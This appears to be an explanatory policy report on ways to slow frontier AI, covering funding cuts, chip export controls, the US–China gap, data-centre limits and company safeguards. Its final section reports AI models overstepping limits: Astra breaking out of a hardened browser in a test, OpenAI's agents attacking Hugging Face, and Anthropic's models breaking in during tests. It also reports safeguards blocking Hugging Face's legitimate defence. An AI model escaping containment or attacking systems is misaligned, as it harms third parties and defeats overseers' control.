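Japan's project was also one reason the United States started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent roughly $1 billion on it over a decade. The agency wanted a self-driving army vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, an AI sceptic, took over DARPA's computing office and cut the AI work sharply. By 1993 a program for building faster computers had replaced the initiative.

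American university laboratories relied heavily on DARPA, so the cut hurt them. But the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the same year, and businesses were losing interest in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions with hand-written rules. Companies that might have replaced DARPA's money were also in trouble. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decline came from the cut and how much from disappointing products.

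Research on self-driving vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1995 two of its researchers crossed the United States in a car that did about 98% of the steering itself. DARPA returned to the subject in 2004 with a prize race for driverless vehicles.

### Stem cells and a better comparison

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Many people objected because the cells came from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for embryonic stem cell research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

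This was formally the field's first clear route to federal money, but scientists had expected more generous terms. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, making them less useful for treatments.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted how often researchers in the United States and elsewhere cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, choosing the papers from a June 2001 government report. A citation is a rough sign that someone has built on the earlier work.

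The American share of world science was falling regardless of the policy, so a simple count would have overstated the policy's effect. The researchers therefore made the same count for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that the policy did not affect. Both fields had a breakthrough in 1998 that American scientists pioneered, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two.

Suppose citations to the papers on RNA interference doubled both in the United States and abroad. If citations to the stem cell papers doubled abroad but grew by only 20% in the United States, American stem cell research would be at 1.2/2, or 60%, of the expected level, a shortfall of 40% by the study's measure.

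American output averaged 41% below the expected level from 2002 to 2007, but the gap narrowed from 59% in 2002–2003 to 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish output from the expected level.

The shortfall was already 51% in 2001, although work on most papers published that year must have begun before the policy was announced in August. The new administration had put all grant proposals in the field on hold early that year. Furman and colleagues suggest that, in addition to the policy itself, uncertainty about it may have discouraged research.

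Private donors and companies replaced much of the missing money, and their contributions seem to have roughly matched federal spending on the field. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments were slower. New Jersey was the first to pay out research grants, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the restrictions increased total funding by drawing in states, industry and charities. That may be true in the long run, but the field still lost several years of work.

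The switch to private money also favoured rich universities. Scientists had to keep privately funded work apart from federal work, which could mean a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, in The Scientist, quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute as saying he was limiting his effort in the field because of such burdens. The top 25 American universities fell about 33% short on average and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions fell 46% short and recovered only partly. American papers with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 but not significantly afterwards.

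These estimates measure the American position relative to the rest of the world. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in the worldwide amount of follow-up research relative to RNA interference, though with only 16 founding papers they could have missed one. Citations also miss new lines of work that no longer refer to the founding papers. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002–2003. They prefer RNA interference as the comparison because scientists who gave up on human embryos could easily move to mouse or adult cells.

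### The pause on gain-of-function experiments

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. These gain-of-function experiments can help identify dangerous natural strains, but an altered virus that escaped might start a pandemic.

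The National Institutes of Health was the main funder, and few others were both able and willing to pay for such work. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the agency later let roughly half of them continue. Other virus research went on. The small number of projects and the lack of an obvious comparison group make it difficult to estimate how much knowledge the pause delayed.

The earlier halt to federal funding for gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals. By early 2019 reviewers had cleared two influenza projects. The White House published a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote stricter rules. He also asked for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money, because grant conditions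 don't apply to it.

### Dominant funders and slow substitutes

| Cut | Who stopped paying | Who else could pay | Effect on research | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, 1973 | Science Research Council | Universities, a few small companies | Edinburgh's department shrank, though cheaper work continued | About ten years |
| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | DARPA | Other agencies and a struggling industry | Fewer large AI projects | Into the 1990s |
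| Stem cells, 2001 | US government, for new cell lines | Donors and companies, later states | American work 59% below the expected level in 2002–2003 | About six years, less at elite universities |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government | Few others | About 20 projects affected, half later exempt | Three years, followed by case-by-case review |

A cut slows a field most when one funder supplies most of the money and others are slow to replace it. If a funder that supplies a share s of the field's money withdraws all of it, and others replace a fraction r of that amount, the field loses s × (1 − r) of its budget. If the funder supplied 80% of the budget and others replaced only 10% of that, the field would lose 72% of its budget. If others eventually replaced 90%, the loss would shrink to 8%.

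The share of money lost is only a rough guide to how much progress is lost. Work on Prolog needed little equipment, but a robot laboratory depended on it. Researchers can also move to a neighbouring subject or country. A field that needs expensive equipment and has only one possible buyer is easier to slow than one that a few people can continue with ordinary computers.

### Public grants in today's AI

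Public grants do not pay for most of the extremely expensive equipment that frontier AI needs. The US National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would match the foundation's annual AI spending in less than nine hours.

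Even if all civilian federal grants for AI totaled five times that budget, or $3.5 billion, they would equal about 0.5% of the four companies' spending. Not all of that spending is for developing new models, but even if only a tenth were, the grants would equal less than 5% of that tenth. The companies could replace every grant with a small increase in their own budgets, although they would probably choose different projects.

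A cut in grants might still leave AI companies with fewer recruits after some years, because universities train many of the researchers they hire. Academics also study the weaknesses of models without depending on AI companies for their salaries, so the cut could reduce independent scrutiny sooner than it slowed any frontier laboratory.

### Where private money could be limited

Anyone who wants to slow frontier AI by limiting its funding therefore has to affect private investment. Shareholders are one possible source of pressure, but when they sell existing shares to other investors, the company loses no cash. A lower share price matters more when the company wants to sell new shares, because it must give up more ownership to raise the same amount.

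Shareholders have already shown doubts about AI spending. On 17 December 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 7.1%, and the software and data-centre company Oracle fell 5.4%. Investors worried about high share prices, uncertain profits and growing debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025). The four technology giants still spent much more in 2026. Other investors can also fund AI, including the Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds, which already own stakes in frontier companies.

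Lenders have more direct control because they can refuse to finance a particular project. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not back a $10 billion Oracle data centre in Michigan. Oracle replied that the financing was still on schedule, according to Morgan's *U.S. stocks drop a fourth day as exit out of AI shares*. In November, the price of insuring Oracle's bonds against default was almost 50% higher than in mid-October, according to Investor.bg's *Една Nvidia не е достатъчна, за да подкрепи нестабилния фондов пазар*, a Bulgarian account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

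If the interest rate on a $10 billion loan rose by two percentage points, the borrower would pay another $200 million a year. That could stop a barely profitable data centre project but would hardly affect one expected to earn billions. Companies that rely on borrowing are therefore more exposed to rate rises than Google or Microsoft, though those two have become more vulnerable now that they also borrow to build.

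These investors and lenders wanted to be paid. None of them were trying to make AI safer, and most would gladly finance faster development if it looked profitable. This kind of financial pressure is strongest when AI disappoints its owners, which is probably also when people are least worried about its capabilities.

A tax on compute would work even when investors were enthusiastic. If the four companies kept their spending plans, a 10% tax on all of that spending would raise about $73 billion, a hundred times the National Science Foundation's AI budget. No major government appears to have taxed training compute. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so they could start by ending those exemptions.

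In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a possible nuclear reactor accident, and electricity companies hesitated to build reactors. Congress removed this obstacle in 1957 by limiting the industry's liability. If frontier AI developers had to insure against catastrophes, insurers could similarly refuse cover or charge more for risky work. So far, insurers have mostly begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, which affects companies that use AI more than those that train it.

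In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. It had announced $13 billion of new investment the same week, so even a settlement of that size did not threaten its research. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it may take too little care to prevent it.

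Divestment, in which funds sell their shares on principle, has long been used against tobacco, fossil fuels and apartheid South Africa. No campaign against frontier AI has yet been as large. Whoever buys the shares may care less about the risks and put less pressure on management. To raise a company's costs, campaigners would have to persuade enough large investors to refuse its new shares and bonds as well. That would matter more now that the largest technology companies no longer pay for everything from their own profits.

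### The market fall of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%. According to NDTV, the chip designer AMD lost 17.3%, its rival Nvidia lost 9.3%, CoreWeave lost 9.8%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.5%. Nam reports in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that the fall wiped out more than $2 trillion of market value.

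Analysts said investors feared tighter regulation and opposition to data centres. The Data Center Moratorium Act was still in committee, but its supporters would now have more influence. The losses fit the analysts' explanation, because companies that supply or rent out data-centre equipment were among those that lost the most.

Other factors also affected prices. Tesla and SpaceX fell sharply, partly because Elon Musk had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans and investors expected Democrats to investigate his companies. Oil prices were also rising amid the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*. The day before, shares had generally risen on the same election news. CoreWeave was down 12.1% in the early afternoon, a larger drop than in NDTV's later figures.

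A share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much it would cost the company, and we cannot separate the two from the price alone. If shares fall 5%, investors may see a 10-percentage-point higher chance of a law that would halve the company's value, or they may be certain of a law that would reduce it by 5%. The first law might stop most new data centres, while the second might be a tax that barely changed what the company built.

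Profits can also fall even if AI development doesn't slow down, for example because customers pay less for AI. Limits on construction could make existing data centres more valuable by keeping competitors from building new ones. So even a correct forecast of a company's profits would not predict how capable its next model will be.

Investors could also be wrong about what Congress will do. President Trump opposes slowing AI and can veto bills. The entrepreneur Ritesh Malik told NDTV that sweeping new laws are unlikely before 2029, though he expects hearings and closer scrutiny of data centres. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the bank OakNorth's Indian operations, thinks capacity already under construction will keep model upgrades on track through 2028 but that later projects face more risk. Less than four weeks after the fall, the outgoing Congress made federal permits for large building projects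 easier to get.

If investors' fears did start to slow development, the first signs would be cancelled chip orders, abandoned building sites and smaller capital budgets.

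## Restricting chips and data centres: what live controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. It wants to keep China behind rather than slow AI everywhere, but these controls are the longest test so far of what developers do when they cannot get all the compute they want.

### Four years of export rules

In 2019 the American and Dutch governments stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced chip-printing machines. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned unlicensed sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip well suited to running finished models. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) criticises officials for taking months to act on such sales despite warnings. In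 December 2024 the department extended the restrictions to the very fast memory that AI chips need.

President Trump's administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in January 2026 approved sales of the much stronger H200. Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect China's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

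None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the government will presume the supplier knew, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago, if the owner starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS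 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need about two months to match the training of DeepSeek-R1, but more than 40 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model the size of those from early 2025, but not a much larger one. It could also rent just under the limit at several sites. Slow connections between the sites would make this a poor way to train one big model, but it would work for small experiments or for serving customers.

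Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that reports on their use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the rule's effects will not appear before 2027.

### How Chinese companies get American chips

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards and used them for AI. These cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just under the export limits.

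Other chips arrive illegally, and nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. One smuggling network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. The US Justice Department has also announced a $2.5 billion case, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that sum would buy some 80,000 H100s.

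Enforcement has made some difference. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But Chinese companies probably lost a much smaller share of their computing power, because they can rent servers abroad without importing them.

Renting chips is the largest channel. Tencent has a deal to rent them from Oracle, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model. If each server held the usual eight chips, they had about 2,400 chips, or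 three times the new limit.

People carry training data out of China in suitcases because computing power is hard to get there. Chinese factories can't easily fill the shortage. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

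RAND argues that Chinese companies still produce such good models because export controls affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A company short of chips can use most of the ones it has for one important model, but it will then have fewer for experiments and customers.

The restrictions on renting may already be having an effect. Zhipu AI has postponed new models because it has less access to chips, and data centres in Asia have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These are early reports, and some companies are adapting, such as DeepSeek, which is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

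Export controls do much less to reduce the world's total computing power. Amazon says it will not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so when Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, another customer, most often an American one, usually buys it. Other customers will probably rent the spare servers in Malaysia too. Export controls alone therefore do little to slow AI in general, but they may give the country that imposes them a larger lead, and so more room to slow its own companies.

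### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day when the leading American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time between those two days. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, which produced the 14-month maximum.

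The scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145, with a plausible range of 140 to 153. That range is about as wide as the rise in American models' scores during 2025. Epoch dates models by their public release, which may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

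More recent estimates vary with the date and the models compared. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that China's best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Taken at face value, its benchmark results suggested that China had caught up, but scaling01 doubts this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 ranked third worldwide on one index soon after its release but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch later put another leading Chinese model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind Claude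 Opus 5.5, and that the gap could reach nine months.

Some analysts compare test scores instead of dates. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. This figure doesn't convert into months, because the last few points on a test can take longer to gain than many earlier ones.

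The gap between American and Chinese models did not steadily widen as the United States tightened its controls. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because we don't know how good Chinese models would have been without them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says those companies stay close through talent, loopholes and copying. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling China more chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, though Nvidia would also have profited from the sales.

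### How much they learn from American models

The gap also depends on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A Chinese company can ask Claude or ChatGPT millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers.

Distillation saves a lot of expensive trial and error. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distilled model can learn from the solutions without repeating all the failures. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

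Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and attributes over 151 million of them to Alibaba. China denies that its companies extract capabilities from American models.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American companies' advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months over their Chinese counterparts. The American companies have about 16 times as much compute, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, and IFP based its estimate on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. From the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments, IFP estimates that it lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months.

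That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the result could be the same if compute mattered less than IFP thinks and distillation also helped less.

The 16-fold ratio is uncertain too. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. That analysis compares countries rather than leading companies, and it is over a year old. But with a ratio of five, IFP's method would give a lead of about eight months before accounting for any copying. DeepSeek's small models were also trained using a larger model whose reasoning was available to copy, whereas American companies try to hide their models' reasoning from outsiders.

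*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes the idea that copying drives Chinese progress. It accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a useful start in reasoning, but predicts that Chinese companies would progress well without such data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines what three Chinese companies used Claude for and finds the likely benefit "very mixed". Much distillation only cleans up data the company already has, which several American models could do.

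ChinaTalk argues that IFP's figure is too low because Chinese companies also benefit from following in ways the figure doesn't count. They can read about methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data much more cheaply a few months after it first appears. Some may also profit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

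Chinese companies may also make up for their lack of chips by finding more efficient algorithms, and DeepSeek has found important ones. But efficiency alone is unlikely to explain the small gap, because a company with more compute can test more ideas, and American companies can adopt the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish.

### What it would cost to slow down

IFP's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. This estimate is an illustration, not a published forecast, and it assumes that each halving of the compute ratio shortens the lead by the same amount of time.

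A ratio of 16 is four doublings. If four doublings correspond to 13 months, an American company that halved its compute for improving models would lose about 3.25 months of lead. The same assumption fits 80,000 Hours' remark that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, since that is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The result also depends on how much Chinese companies could still copy from slower rivals:

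| American compute for improving models | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of today's | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| An eighth | 3.3 | 3.3 behind | 1.6 |

The last column is more plausible when the gap is small because, as in Gan's race model, a follower gains less from copying as it gets closer to the leader.

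On these numbers, the United States could halve its research compute and stay ahead. Larsen and Dean's more drastic 15% cap would leave the company in their example with just under a quarter of its capabilities compute. China would then draw level or remain about three months behind, depending on how much copying helped.

Most ordinary safety rules would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules people propose would reduce American companies' advantage by 1–2%. By the calculation above, losing 2% of their compute would delay them by about three days.

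The calculation assumes that China's compute stays the same relative to America's original amount, and that limits on compute slow the search for better algorithms no more than they did in the past data. It also doesn't apply to a complete pause, during which Chinese companies could eventually overtake American ones through their own research, as in Gan's model.

### Would Chinese companies slow down too?

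tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how the gap would change during a slowdown. Like Gan, they separate a follower's own progress from what it gets from the leader, and only the second part would shrink if American progress slowed.

ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. It considers two policies the government could adopt, either limiting the compute or AI assistance that companies use for research or making them wait longer before releasing new models.

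Like the AI Futures Project, ChinaTalk expects limits on American research to leave Chinese companies with less to copy. An American company that gave up half its compute would also lose less than half its capability, since each further step in capability takes several times as much compute.

Delaying release works differently. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies keep their new models private for an extra six months. Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to copy, while the Americans continued their research. The real gap might stay the same or even grow, but it would look smaller because Epoch and most others compare only public models. An outsider could mistake the delay for a Chinese breakthrough.

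The delay would also reduce American companies' revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost customers would turn to Chinese models. It expects the true gap to survive, but its argument depends on the models remaining secret. If a spy stole one during the six months, much of the benefit would be lost.

If distillation matters as little as its doubters think, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies only a little. Chinese companies could also depend less on American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly said that copying Claude could help close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, similarly warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower without more originality. An American slowdown would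 give both men another reason to invest in original research.

American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning has dropped from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, the United States would have a larger lead and so more room to slow down. But Chinese companies would by then have learned to manage with less help, so a slowdown would hold them back less.

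The defences may not last, as Anthropic admits. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. And when an AI agent writes software, the customer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of 16 million Chinese exchanges with Claude came from MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of coding. Copying may help most with coding, which is also where a lead matters most because it is the skill that most helps an AI model speed up AI research.

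Even a reliable estimate of the gap might not settle the political argument. Amodei wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer on how large a lead would be enough. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that every month counts. By that standard, even a small slowdown is unacceptable. Yet Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to protect every month.

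### Limits on building data centres

Construction limits affect every company that wants to build in a place, whatever its nationality. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and resumed approvals on a small scale in 2022. This limited growth in Singapore, but much of the capacity moved across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, which quickly became one of the largest data-centre hubs in the region. Malaysia and Singapore now host most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

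Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in about 2021 because it feared running short of power. Data centres' share of the country's electricity use still rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023. Companies that already had permission kept filling their sites with equipment. A halt to approvals can therefore take years to reduce growth, which gives developers time to find land and power elsewhere.

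American towns and counties have even less influence over the total. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data-centre applications for a year in August 2025. That month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project, but the developer continued outside the city limits with a different cooling system. A company would run out of places to build only if many towns refused at once.

Electricity shortages are harder to avoid. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said the company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Idle chips train nothing, so a power shortage temporarily reduces the compute in use instead of just moving it elsewhere. Companies can shorten the wait by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but this costs more and often angers neighbours.

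AI companies have mostly dealt with the shortage of memory by outbidding other buyers. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main producers, announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply more to large customers such as AI data centres. The shortage therefore raises prices for most AI companies and leaves less memory for laptops and phones. Huawei cannot outbid other buyers, because the export rules forbid selling it the memory.

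If the earlier calculation applies to the whole industry as well as to the gap between two countries, cutting all American AI companies' compute by a tenth would delay them by about two weeks. To delay them by six and a half months, governments would have to remove three-quarters of their compute and stop them from replacing it elsewhere.

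## Protection from misuse and company pauses: what they restrict and what they leave running

AI companies also limit their own models, even when nobody restricts their chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates "capability restraint" from work that makes AI safer or measures its risks. Misuse safeguards are mostly safety work. They can slow a company by using its staff and compute, but they don't stop it from building a more capable model.

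### What each safeguard limits

Companies train their models to refuse some requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that look for dangerous conversations. They also check who the user is. OpenAI, for example, refuses a wider range of hacking questions from accounts it considers risky. Refusals and user checks restrict use, but the company's own researchers can still work with the same model without them.

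Restricted access limits a dangerous capability to selected customers, and delays its release to everyone else if the company plans to widen access later. A company can instead postpone releasing the whole model. Anthropic postponed some launches in 2026 while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

Companies also protect a model's parameters, or weights, from theft. A thief could run the model without the company's user checks and train it further. Weight security doesn't directly serve any of the four aims (pacing, pausing, delaying release or restricting use), but the other safeguards depend on it. It can also slow rivals by leaving them less to copy, as in Gan's race model.

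### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, is an example of restricted access. In August, while the model was still in development, OpenAI announced that the model might have reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. This internal policy matches precautions to a model's capabilities. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step.

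By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI decided to sell Astra widely but withhold its most advanced hacking capabilities from nearly everyone. The first testers with full access were the US government and other organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, 2026). OpenAI would then widen access through Daybreak, its program for security professionals, which it had split into two tiers in August, with a more advanced model for the higher tier (Moon, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, 2026).

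Many organisations have since gained some access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, the EU's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry that protects civilian infrastructure. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services.

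In OpenAI's tests, the version of Astra released to ordinary customers refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

These restrictions did not stop OpenAI from developing better hacking models. Two months later, on 5 November, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.5% on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 42.4% for Astra, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI again gave the model to a small group first.

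OpenAI limited access to give defenders a head start, not to slow research, and there is some evidence that defenders got one. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which OpenAI says the software's owners have patched. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, covered 948 potential problems and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per problem.

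### Do safeguards slow research or speed it up?

Some safeguards take resources from research. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began monitoring much more of what its models do during training and testing. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

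If half of a company's research compute went to activity it had to monitor in this way, monitoring would add 10% to the total compute its research needs. A company with a fixed supply of chips would then have to cut its research by about 9%. That would delay it by a little under two weeks, by the rough conversion used earlier for chip restrictions. The delay would happen once, not every month, unless monitoring took a growing share of compute.

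Protection from misuse also takes up scarce staff. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from training and running models to safety and security in 2026, and was moving more than 100 others by the end of November. It also built isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. People doing this work are not making models more capable, although better security software may later save them time.

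Safeguards arguably also speed up AI development by making AI products acceptable, much as better brakes let railways run faster trains. A hospital or a power company might refuse to buy an AI agent without protections. OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and under its own framework it could not have released Astra without stronger safeguards. The sales help pay for the next model, and a company that avoids scandals may also avoid stricter laws.

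Astra's development supports part of this argument. OpenAI paused some training until it had better safeguards, then resumed. The safeguards took time to build, but once they were in place, the company no longer had that reason to wait.

But safeguards can also drive customers away. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the July attack, safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies gain more sales from safeguards than they lose. Even if they do, the extra money would speed up research only if a lack of money was slowing it. A company that is waiting for electricity or chips can't immediately turn more revenue into a better model.

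### The pauses of 2026

Misuse safeguards could not prevent attacks like the one in July, which came from OpenAI's own research, so the company had to stop some of its training.

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted their work more than once in the second half of 2026:

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face, then signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Ended |
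| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Apparently ended |
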